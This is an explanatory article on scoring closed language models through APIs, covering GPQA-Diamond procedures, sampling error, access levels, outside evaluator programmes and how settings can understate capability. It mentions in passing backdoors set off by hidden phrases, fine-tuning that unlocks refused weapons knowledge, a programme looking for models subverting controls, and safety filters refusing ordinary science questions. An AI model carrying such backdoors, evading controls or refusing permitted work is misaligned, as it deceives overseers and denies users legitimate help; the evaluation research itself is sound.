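# Evaluating closed language models by prompting them through an API, and the limits of what the scores show

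## How a score is produced through an API

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. It works in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word or part of a longer one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models, and anyone with enough computing power can run them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can only send inputs and read outputs.

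Researchers test a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A researcher's script sends a prompt to an endpoint, the address where a provider serves one named model, and gets a response. To produce a score, the researcher sends a few hundred or a few thousand questions, marks the replies and publishes the average, usually as a single percentage.

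### A test and one of its questions

GPQA is a convenient example because it is among the simplest tests of its kind. David Rein and colleagues built it from 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those fields. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gives an average score of 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with or working towards a PhD in the right field got 65% of the questions right. Skilled non-experts got 34%, even with unrestricted use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. GPQA-Diamond, the hardest subset, contains 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

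GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA-Diamond when the benchmark came out. In November 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model providers, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, at 96.5%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists the benchmark as "legacy" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* methodology. GPQA-Diamond therefore no longer separates the best models well, but nearly everyone has run it, so it is useful for comparing procedures.

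Inspect Evals' *GPQA* page gives an example question about two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The task is to choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist clearly distinguish the two levels. By the uncertainty principle, a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and the uncertainty is roughly the reduced Planck constant (6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV·s) divided by the lifetime. That is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ eV for the first state and a tenth of that for the second. Only option A, 10⁻⁴ eV, is larger than these uncertainties, so it is the correct answer.

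### From question to request

The evaluator first puts the question into a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every question in the test. In the Inspect Evals example this is an instruction to reply with nothing except "ANSWER:" and a letter. (By default the library lets the model reason in writing first.)

The script then puts the prompt in a request. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces, describes the contents. The question goes in a user message. A system message, which OpenAI calls a developer message for its newer models, can come before it and give instructions that the model should follow whatever the user sends. The request also names a model, with or without a date (gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 or gpt-5.5).

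The evaluator also chooses settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. On OpenAI's interface it runs from 0 to 2, and near 0 the model almost always chooses the most likely token. Reasoning effort sets how much reasoning the model does before it answers, on a scale defined by the provider, which at OpenAI runs from "none" to "max". The evaluator can also cap the length of the output and, on some models, request logprobs, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it chose and to their most likely alternatives. A logprob of −0.1 means a probability of about 90%.

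Not every model accepts every setting. Claude Opus 5 rejects any request with a temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. If an evaluator leaves a setting unspecified, the model uses its default, and defaults differ between models. Reasoning effort defaults to "high" on Claude Opus 5 and "medium" on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* page, GPT-5.1 defaults to "none", so it does no reasoning unless the request turns it on. Evaluation software can also change a setting before sending the request. Inspect, the testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), changes a reasoning effort of "max" to "xhigh" for OpenAI models older than GPT-5.6, because those models have no "max".

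Longer tasks, such as repairing software, also need a scaffold, which is a program that runs the model as an agent by giving it tools and calling it in a loop. GPQA-Diamond does not need one, which removes a large source of variation in scores.

### On the provider's side

The request then reaches the served system, which is everything between the request and the reply. It includes the model, any instructions the provider adds, filters, the serving software, and the routing that decides which machine or model handles the request.

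Much of this process is hidden from the evaluator. A reasoning model may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of private reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI bills for these tokens without showing them. Anthropic also omits the thinking text by default on Claude Opus 5, though a developer can request a summary. Filters may also intervene. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* describes classifiers, which are separate detectors for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and states that they sometimes flag normal content. That could easily happen on a test full of graduate chemistry and biology questions.

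The evaluator also cannot count on getting the same reply to the same request. OpenAI used to recommend a "seed" setting for repeatable output but has since deprecated it, and never guaranteed that it would make results identical.

The evaluator controls the template, the system message, the model name, any settings the provider exposes, the number of repeats and the marking, while the provider controls the weights behind the name, the defaults, the filters and the systems that run the model. Providers leave some of what they do unreported, and evaluators often fail to report their own choices too. For example, the published GPQA-Diamond score for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 was 65%, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in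 settings but could not say which, because those who publish benchmark results often leave out the prompt and the temperature.

That case looks unusual. Epoch AI later compared its own results with the published ones for eight developers' leading models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. But with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the comparison could only have detected gaps of roughly 4 to 6 points or more.

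### From reply to mark

A grader, which can be a fixed rule, a program or a second language model, decides whether the reply counts as correct. For GPQA-Diamond it is normally a pattern-matching rule. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* page describes a typical one, which strips out any reasoning blocks and then searches the remaining text for an answer from A to D. If the reply to the quantum question ends with "Answer: A", the mark is 1.

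A model that works out a physics problem correctly but ends with "so the first option is right" may score 0 because its answer is in the wrong format. This happens often enough to push some models' average scores below chance. In Epoch AI's runs, which counted only correctly formatted answers, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% and open-mistral-7b 13% on a test where random guessing would average 25%. A reply can also reach the length cap while the model is still reasoning, and the evaluator may then pay for thousands of tokens and receive no visible text. OpenAI advises leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens for this reason. An unfinished reply also scores 0 unless someone checks the logs.

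The last step is to average the marks. Many evaluators ask each question several times. Liquid AI, for example, asks five times and divides the number of correct replies by the total, 990.

### Four ways to run the same test

Most evaluators rebuild GPQA-Diamond in their own software rather than use the code that came with it. Epoch AI has compared how four widely used libraries do this.

| Library | Text around the question | System message | Default temperature |
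|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer, lists the options, ends with a cue to think step by step | None | 0.0 (for models behind an API) |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1; other texts for ChatGPT-based models and two Claude models; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
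| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Question and options first, then a request to give the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | As in simple-evals, without the request for step-by-step thinking | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

The lm-evaluation-harness entry is one of several setups in that library. Epoch AI's procedure is a fifth setup, with an empty system message and the provider's default temperature. People will call the result of any of the five "the GPQA-Diamond score". Whether the differences between setups matter is hard to test with the benchmark's 198 questions.

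### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the questions in a test as a random draw from an endless pool of similar ones. The evaluator wants the model's average over the pool and has only the sample. If $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ the number of questions, with each question asked once, the standard error (the typical distance between the sample's score and the pool's) is

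$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model scores 77% on 198 questions, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23 / 198}$, or about 3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or roughly 6 points, so it runs from about 71% to 83%.

Even that is probably too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula tends to understate uncertainty, often badly, when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model got all 198 questions right, the formula would give a standard error of zero.

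Asking each question several times reduces the noise from variation in the model's replies, but not the noise from which questions happen to be in the test. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a test of 198 questions, his formulas then give a standard error of 3.6 points with one run, 2.4 with five, and 2.1 with infinitely many. An analyst who treated five runs as 990 separate questions would wrongly get 1.6, which is lower than the standard error with infinitely many runs.

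Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the noise, even though it looks cheaper. On a true-or-false test, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one that it always gets right, and a question that it gets right 40% of the time becomes one that it always gets wrong. This triples the variance between questions in his first example and moves the expected score from 67% to 75% in his second. So the first library in the table, which uses temperature 0, may be measuring a somewhat different quantity from the third, which uses 1.0. When a model answers without reasoning first, logprobs are a better fix, because the evaluator can use the probability of the correct letter as the mark, which removes the noise from sampling a single reply.

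### Epoch AI's test of prompts and temperatures

Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on GPQA-Diamond at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The experiment is too small to show that the prompt makes no difference. If two settings each have a standard error of 3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.2 and must exceed 8 points to be significant. (Repeated runs, or matching the two sets of answers question by question, would lower this threshold.) A template that lowered the model's score by 5 points would probably have gone undetected. The experiment also doesn't show that prompts can move a score by 6 points (12 questions on this test), because Epoch AI saw variation of the same size when it changed nothing.

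Epoch AI thinks that prompts usually have little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests, although they mattered more in the past and can still matter a great deal when the model works as an agent. That may well be right, but it needs other evidence, because this result comes from one model on one multiple-choice test.

### What the number belongs to

An evaluator using an API observes only the result of one procedure applied to a served system on a particular day. The phrase "the model's score" can refer to that result, but it can also refer to the served system or to the model inside it, meaning a particular set of weights.

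In December 2025, Inspect Evals published scores of 65.2% for GPT-5.1, 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 92.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Sampling error cannot explain the gap of almost 28 points between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the reasoning setting might. The results don't include effort levels, and if the evaluator left GPT-5.1 at its default, it did no reasoning. The GPT-5.1 run took about two minutes and the Gemini run seventy, which is consistent with GPT-5.1 not reasoning. If so, 65.2% is a valid score for GPT-5.1 without reasoning but a poor guide to what the model can do.

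Sometimes people want to measure the served system itself. OpenRouter runs GPQA-Diamond partly as a health check. If two providers serve the same model and one scores far lower, that provider's endpoint probably has a fault.

The served system differed sharply from the model itself in the case of Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards led to many refusals on science questions. The testing company Vals AI used an option that sends refused requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a GPQA-Diamond score of 93.18% with this option and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Nearly 38 of those 93 points therefore came from a different model's answers. Either figure may matter to a customer choosing a service, but neither estimates how Claude Fable 5 itself would do with the safeguards off.

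## Why researchers rely on API access, and what it lets them conclude

Many researchers avoid most of the uncertainty about the system they are testing by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves. Others still test closed models through an API because the strongest models are closed, the largest open-weight models are expensive to run, and most people use these models as hosted services.

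### The strongest models

The strongest public models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all keep those models' weights private. The best open-weight models are some months behind, which rules them out for some research. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed 12 AI researchers, seven of whom mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models. One described "variable binding", in which the user tells the model that x and y stand for certain words and then continues the conversation using x and y. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models of the time struggled, so they were of little use for studying how the ability works. Those models are long out of date, but the same problem recurs whenever closed models gain an ability first.

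Bucknall and Trager also sorted 66 AI safety papers by how the researchers accessed the models. In 32, the researchers or their employer had built the model, and 22 used open-source models. Only six relied on an API alone, and five of those were evaluations. An API suits evaluation because evaluators mostly need a model's inputs and outputs, whereas researchers studying how a model works need access to its internals.

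### The cost of hosting

To run a model, a researcher has to load its weights into memory, usually on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most language models). *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) gives a figure of about 8 gigabytes just to load Qwen-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, which works out to one byte per weight.

Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has roughly one trillion weights, so at one byte each it needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. It uses only about 32 billion weights for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all of them have to be in memory. If each GPU has 80 gigabytes, the weights alone need 13 GPUs. Storing each weight in half a byte reduces this to seven but makes the weights less precise. The text being processed needs additional memory.

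Few academic groups work at this scale. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and found a median of four GPUs per paper. The most common type was Nvidia's A100, which has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so the typical project had no more than 320 gigabytes. The true median may be higher, since only about one paper in six stated its number of GPUs, and 46% of the authors whose papers could be checked against a survey had used more than they reported. Even eight A100s would hold only the compressed version of Kimi K2.

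An API makes the same kind of experiment cheap. Suppose a provider charges an illustrative $15 per million output tokens and an evaluator makes 5,000 calls with 2,000-token replies. Those 10 million tokens cost $150, while GPUs of this class cost thousands of dollars each. If reasoning brings each reply to 20,000 tokens, the bill rises to $1,500. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that API experiments can get "pretty expensive" when the results have to be statistically significant.

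The cost of hardware is a reason to use an API, but much less of a reason to use a closed model, because other companies host open-weight models and sell access to them. For example, *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* describes a test on radiology reports that used OpenAI's API for GPT-4.1 and the API of a hosting company, Together AI, for the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers could test both models with a few API calls, but anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.3 and check the result later.

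### What people use

Doctors, students and office workers mostly use language models as hosted services, so a study of what these people get should test those services. *Performance and reliability of large language models* tested ten models on the European Board of Hand Surgery examination through the models' public websites, because most clinical and educational users reach them that way.

A chat website may add its own instructions, web search and a memory of past conversations, all of which a bare API request may lack. An API score is therefore a good guide to what a software developer gets from the model, but a weaker one to what a patient using ChatGPT gets.

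### How many papers use closed models

How much researchers rely on closed models depends heavily on the field. *Position* (2025), a paper on open and closed models in healthcare, searched the titles and abstracts of preprints posted up to June 2024 for specific language models by name. It counted 2,982 papers that named closed models, 2,283 that named open ones and 933 that named both. The three counts add up to the paper's total of 6,198, so they don't seem to overlap, and about 63% of the papers named at least one closed model.

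Medical research relies more heavily on closed models. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found that 170 of 187 studies tested ChatGPT and only 25 tested any open-source model. In *Large language models in healthcare*, a broader review, 49 studies (63%) tested proprietary GPT-type APIs and 12 (15%) tested open-source base models. At the machine-learning conferences that Hao and colleagues examined, however, Meta's open-weight Llama models were used more than GPT. The difference is probably because machine-learning researchers more often want to retrain a model or look inside it, while medical teams want to know whether a product gives good answers. None of these counts is recent enough to show what researchers were using in 2026.

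### Levels of access

An ordinary API customer has close to the least access a tester can have. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the alternatives:

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to any input the evaluator chooses | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated attacks that need only the replies |
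| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Also attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model, without copying its weights | Also gradient-based attacks, study of the internals, fine-tuning |
| White-box | The weights themselves, with everything computed from them | Also copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation, code, training data, the developer's own test results | Checks on data and methods, tests aimed at gaps in the developer's testing |

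An API that returns logprobs therefore counts as grey-box, but only just.

White-box access includes activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input, and gradients, which show how a small change in a weight or an input would change the result. Gradients can help an evaluator find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. If the phrase is five tokens long and the model knows 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible phrases, and an evaluator who can only send prompts will almost certainly never find the right one. With gradients, the evaluator can guide the search by seeing which changes to the input push the model towards the behaviour, though the search can still fail.

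A model that always refuses questions about weapons may still have learned the answers. Researchers who only query the model see just the refusals, but a short round of fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, may get it to answer.

Outside-the-box access, such as developer documentation, can settle questions that access to the weights cannot. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards replies people prefer. After publication, the researcher learned from several credible sources that the model had never been trained this way, so the explanation was irrelevant. A line in the developer's documentation about how the model was trained would have prevented the mistake.

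Bucknall and Trager divide access by what the researcher does: sampling replies, fine-tuning, inspecting the internals, modifying them, and a "meta" category for training data, related models and other information. Separating inspection from modification is useful because a provider can allow one without the other. For example, a researcher could switch off part of a model and watch how its replies change without seeing the values inside. Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API" for trusted outsiders, with stable versions, token scores, fine-tuning and more information about each model. This could give researchers much more access than a commercial API while the weights stay on the company's machines.

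### What outside evaluators get in 2026

A small number of organisations get far more access than ordinary customers, but at the start of the year even their access was still fairly restricted. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reported that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, limited information, and days rather than weeks to work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

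In the scheme that Charnock and colleagues propose, "black-box" access is broad enough to include a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, the model's raw reasoning, and the option to turn off the safety filters. These would remove obstacles that an API customer has to work around or guess at.

Access then grew quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR saw the models' raw reasoning and received non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. But a company could redact its own information, and could withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to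 its assessment.

METR has also had outside-the-box access. To write the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of an Anthropic risk report, METR's reviewers used five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

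In November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes a programme for four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, so its access is effectively white-box.

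Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers share this complaint. OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

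Even the narrower terms allow much more access than a university group can get. A few named organisations may see training data and unreleased models, but nearly everyone else who tests a closed model sends prompts to its API and scores the replies.

### Three obstacles to inference

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) ask which scientific conclusions API access can support. They focus on conclusions that carry over, at least to some degree, to a model's future behaviour, and find three obstacles to drawing them.

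The versioning problem is that a provider can change or retire the system behind a name, so a result from one month may not hold in the next and nobody may be able to repeat it. The credit assignment problem is that a closed service may contain filters, tools, provider-added prompts and several models, and an outsider sees only what the whole system does and can't tell which part produced a result. For example, a service with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the language model inside it. In an extreme case, nearly 38 points of Claude Fable 5's GPQA-Diamond score came from an older model, and this came to light only because the tester knew about the rerouting.

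The text a model returns often lacks information the researcher needs, such as the probabilities of other replies the model could have given.

From these obstacles Michaelov and colleagues derive a table of what each kind of model can support, which in simplified form is:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
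| Generate solutions that someone can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle, if versioning is solved | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
| Explain a model from its behaviour | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain a model from its internals | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

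The first two rows need no assumptions about the system. Whether a mathematical proof is correct doesn't depend on what produced it, so a correct proof from a closed model remains correct after the provider retires the model.

Explaining a difference in scores takes much more information than measuring it. Bucknall and Trager mention researchers who wanted to measure the effect of instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) but declined to compare OpenAI's InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they couldn't establish that instruction tuning was the only difference between the two. The comparison would have shown which model did better, but not whether instruction tuning was the reason.

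### What missing logprobs prevent

A model's token probabilities give an evaluator a measure of its confidence. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer "pneumonia" when asked for a medical diagnosis, one with a probability of 95% and the other with 40% and the rest spread over other diseases. The text of the two answers is identical, but a doctor would want to treat them differently.

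When an API doesn't return token probabilities, repeated sampling can recover some of the same information. If an evaluator asks the same question 100 times and gets "pneumonia" 70 times, the estimated probability is 70%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. For models that reason before answering, sampling is probably the better method even when token probabilities are available. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer gets a probability near 1 even if another run would have produced a different one.

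Sampling doesn't work for comparing two whole sentences. A standard way to test a model's grasp of grammar is to take a pair such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is", and see which one the model finds more probable. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, each given the tokens before it, so its logarithm is a sum of logprobs:

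$$\log P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

If a sentence has ten tokens and each has a probability of 10%, the whole sentence has a probability of one in ten billion. An evaluator would need about ten billion samples to see it once, and many more to compare its probability with that of the other sentence in the pair.

The logprobs that some APIs provide don't solve this either, because the test needs the probabilities of words chosen by the evaluator, not by the model. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has offered those since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, which are no longer available. Providers have a commercial reason to withhold token probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

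The same limit affects tests of common sense. In another example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater to use as one. She could use leaves, though they would be an odd choice, but not water. A model with or without this common sense may give "clothes" as its most likely continuation, so the researcher needs to know whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water".

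The obvious workaround is to ask the model directly which sentence is grammatical, but this also requires the model to follow the question and reason about language. Earlier research suggests that this approach favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Closed models tend to be both, so the workaround could overstate their advantage over open-weight models.

Prompting a model to state its probabilities has a similar flaw. If it outputs "pneumonia, 80%", it has generated the "80" in the same way as the rest of the text. A language model has no direct access to its output probabilities, so the stated number may not match them.

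Stated confidence can still be useful. An evaluator can collect all the answers a model marked as 80% certain and check whether about 80% of them are right. If they are, a doctor could reasonably rely on the numbers for similar questions. But the check wouldn't show what the model's token probabilities are, and the evaluator would have to repeat it for a new model or a very different set of questions.

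### How far "only in principle" holds

Taken literally, the table's assessment of evaluation and comparison would count against most published scores of closed models. It is too strict as a general rule, but it is correct about many particular claims.

Michaelov and colleagues take ChatGPT in a browser as their example of a closed model. An API offers more, including dated model names and some control over settings. They reply that no provider they know of combines exact versions, lasting access to old ones, and assurances that outsiders can trust. They appear to be right, but a week-long study needs only an exact version and some trust in the provider to get a sound result. Lasting access matters when someone wants to repeat the study.

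The verdict also doesn't account for the size of the effects. A hidden change that moves a score by 2 points undermines a claimed lead of 1 point but hardly affects a lead of 20. In Epoch AI's comparison of its own GPQA-Diamond scores with published ones, the largest gap was 2.8 points. If hidden changes routinely moved scores by 10 or 20 points, that comparison would probably have shown it. However, it covers only one simple test, and the effect can be large when filters are triggered, as with Claude Fable 5. Evaluators therefore have to check for refusals and rerouting before they attribute a score to the model itself.

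Michaelov and colleagues make a related objection to choosing closed models because they perform better. They consider that claim unreliable because it is itself a comparison between models. The objection is strong against picking a closed model because it is 2 points ahead on a leaderboard. It is much weaker when a closed system does something that no open-weight model has managed, because that claim requires only the first row of the table.

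Another reply is that a study of a commercial service as a whole doesn't need access to its parts. A hospital choosing between two products wants to know which gives better answers, regardless of whether the model or a search tool is responsible. Michaelov and colleagues largely agree. They write that if versioning were solved, researchers could evaluate and compare closed models as complete commercial products, though without learning why one does better. They think research on how AI affects people and society should generally use the systems people actually have, with an explicit justification. They also accept closed models for documenting harms, since even one harmful reply from a widely used product can matter.

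They don't accept that a result about a service will last, but a researcher can limit the claim to a date. "This service answered 80% of these medical questions correctly in November 2026" is not a prediction about December, so it falls outside their definition of evaluation, and the nearest row in their table is the existence proof. But the result shows more than an existence proof, which needs only one success. It estimates a success rate, with a standard error, for a product that people were using at the time. Its practical weakness is that the hospital will probably read the paper months later, when the provider may have changed the product.

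## What a model can do and what a prompt gets it to do

A success rate measures how a service performed on a particular date with one evaluator's prompts and settings. Most readers of a benchmark score want to know what the model can do, which may be considerably more.

### Capability and elicited performance

Elicitation is the choice of prompts, tools and settings with which an evaluator tries to get a model to show what it can do. A model's elicited performance is its score with one such choice. Its capability on a task is the best score it could reach with any choice from some agreed range, with its weights unchanged. If $E$ is the range of setups and $s(e)$ is the model's long-run score with setup $e$, then

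$$C = \max_{e \in E} s(e)$$

so every individual score is a lower bound on the capability $C$. The range needs limits. A prompt that contains the answers would give almost any model a perfect score, and a model with access to a chess program could beat a grandmaster. Whether a code interpreter belongs in $E$ depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and some disputes about what a model can do are really about what $E$ should include.

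Suppose a model gets 80% of a set of new physics problems right. Apart from sampling error, this shows that the model can solve such problems at least that often under those conditions, however good or bad the prompt was. The problems must be new because a model that saw the answers in training may only be repeating them.

If the model gets 20%, the same reasoning shows only that its capability is at least 20%. The argument from failure needs a second premise:

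1. The model scored 20% with this setup.
2. No other setup in the range would have scored much higher.
3. So the model's capability is about 20%.

The second premise is easy to leave unstated and hard to defend, because several ordinary settings can lower a score a great deal.

### Reasoning lost between calls

A scaffold calls the model many times during a task, and a reasoning model thinks before each step. The interface and the evaluator's script determine whether the model can see its earlier thinking at the next step. Coffey and Mital (2025) explain in *Why we built the Responses API* that OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, drops the reasoning between calls, while the newer Responses API keeps it. They report that GPT-5 scored 5% better through the newer interface on TAUBench, where the model acts as a customer-service agent. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a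 3% gain on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, with the same prompt and setup.

The effect was much larger for MiniMax-M2, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. MiniMax (2025) compared runs that kept the earlier reasoning with runs that discarded it. On Tau², a successor to TAUBench, the model scored 87 with the reasoning and 64 without it. The gap was 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, but only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

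Epoch AI attributes the 23-point gap on the customer-service test to using MiniMax's own interface, but the score also depends on how the evaluator's script uses that interface. The interface returns the model's reasoning in a separate field, which the script has to send back with the next request. A script that used MiniMax's interface but left out this field would presumably still get the low score.

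A similar problem affected ARC-AGI-3, a set of small 2D games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics but scored only 13.3% on the public games. The benchmark's official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it discarded the oldest moves as well. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it. The score rose to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.)

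The benchmark's organisers deliberately chose a generic scaffold to make comparisons fairer and models' weaknesses easier to see. The 13.3% is a valid score for GPT-5.6 Sol with that scaffold, but it greatly understates what the model could learn from these games.

These figures come from companies that benefit from higher scores, so their exact size deserves some caution. The newer Responses API also doesn't always get more out of a model. A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI Responses API changes models behavior* found that gpt-4o-mini answered one prompt with detailed reasoning through Chat Completions but with only a "rejected" tag through the Responses API. Lost reasoning can't explain the difference, since gpt-4o-mini isn't a reasoning model. This is one person's observation, but it suggests that an evaluator should try both interfaces.

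### Cut-off replies

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions. In one example, an insurance policy doesn't cover property that builders damage just to reach a defect. Projects worth at least £100 million are covered for this damage unless the defect is in the design, and projects worth at least £500 million are covered even if it is.

An early version of the paper reported that GPT-5.3 got 3 of 11 such questions right (27%). The authors then found that their software had cut off some replies before the model wrote an answer and marked the empty replies wrong. After they fixed this, GPT-5.3 got 7 of 11 right (64%).

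With only eleven questions, the authors' 95% interval for the corrected score runs from 35% to 85%. Their company, Aethis, makes a rule engine that competes in the benchmark and scores 100%, so they had little incentive to look for faults that made the language models seem worse, but they did publish this one. They also withdrew a claim that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of 11 at low reasoning effort, because it got all 11 when they repeated the test and logged every call.

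Even the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI advises leaving for reasoning may be too few. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 to run GPQA-Diamond properly.

### Reasoning effort

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for American law schools. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, had an API that let Ku turn thinking off:

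| Model | Questions | Thinking on | Thinking off | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77 | 98.7% | 93.5% | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 77 | 98.7% | 90.9% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 | 1,037 | 98.8% | 95.5% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,037 | 97.9% | 95.4% | 2.5 |

The losses are calculated from unrounded scores. The largest, almost 8 points, amounts to six questions. The losses on the 1,037 questions are smaller but more certain, although the models may have seen some of those questions in training. Even a few points matter when scores are near 100%. GPT-5 made almost four times as many mistakes when its error rate rose from 1.2% to 4.5%. Changing the prompt made hardly any difference to the strongest models.

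More thinking can also lower a score. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 models with and without thinking on factual questions. Thinking helped 18 of them, by as much as 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points. The paper attributes the losses largely to models declining to answer more often when they think first. On a test that gives no credit for declining, a model that declines more often scores lower even if its factual knowledge is the same. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive visual puzzles and also found that raising the effort helped only some of them. Evaluators can't assume that the maximum setting will produce the highest score.

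### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

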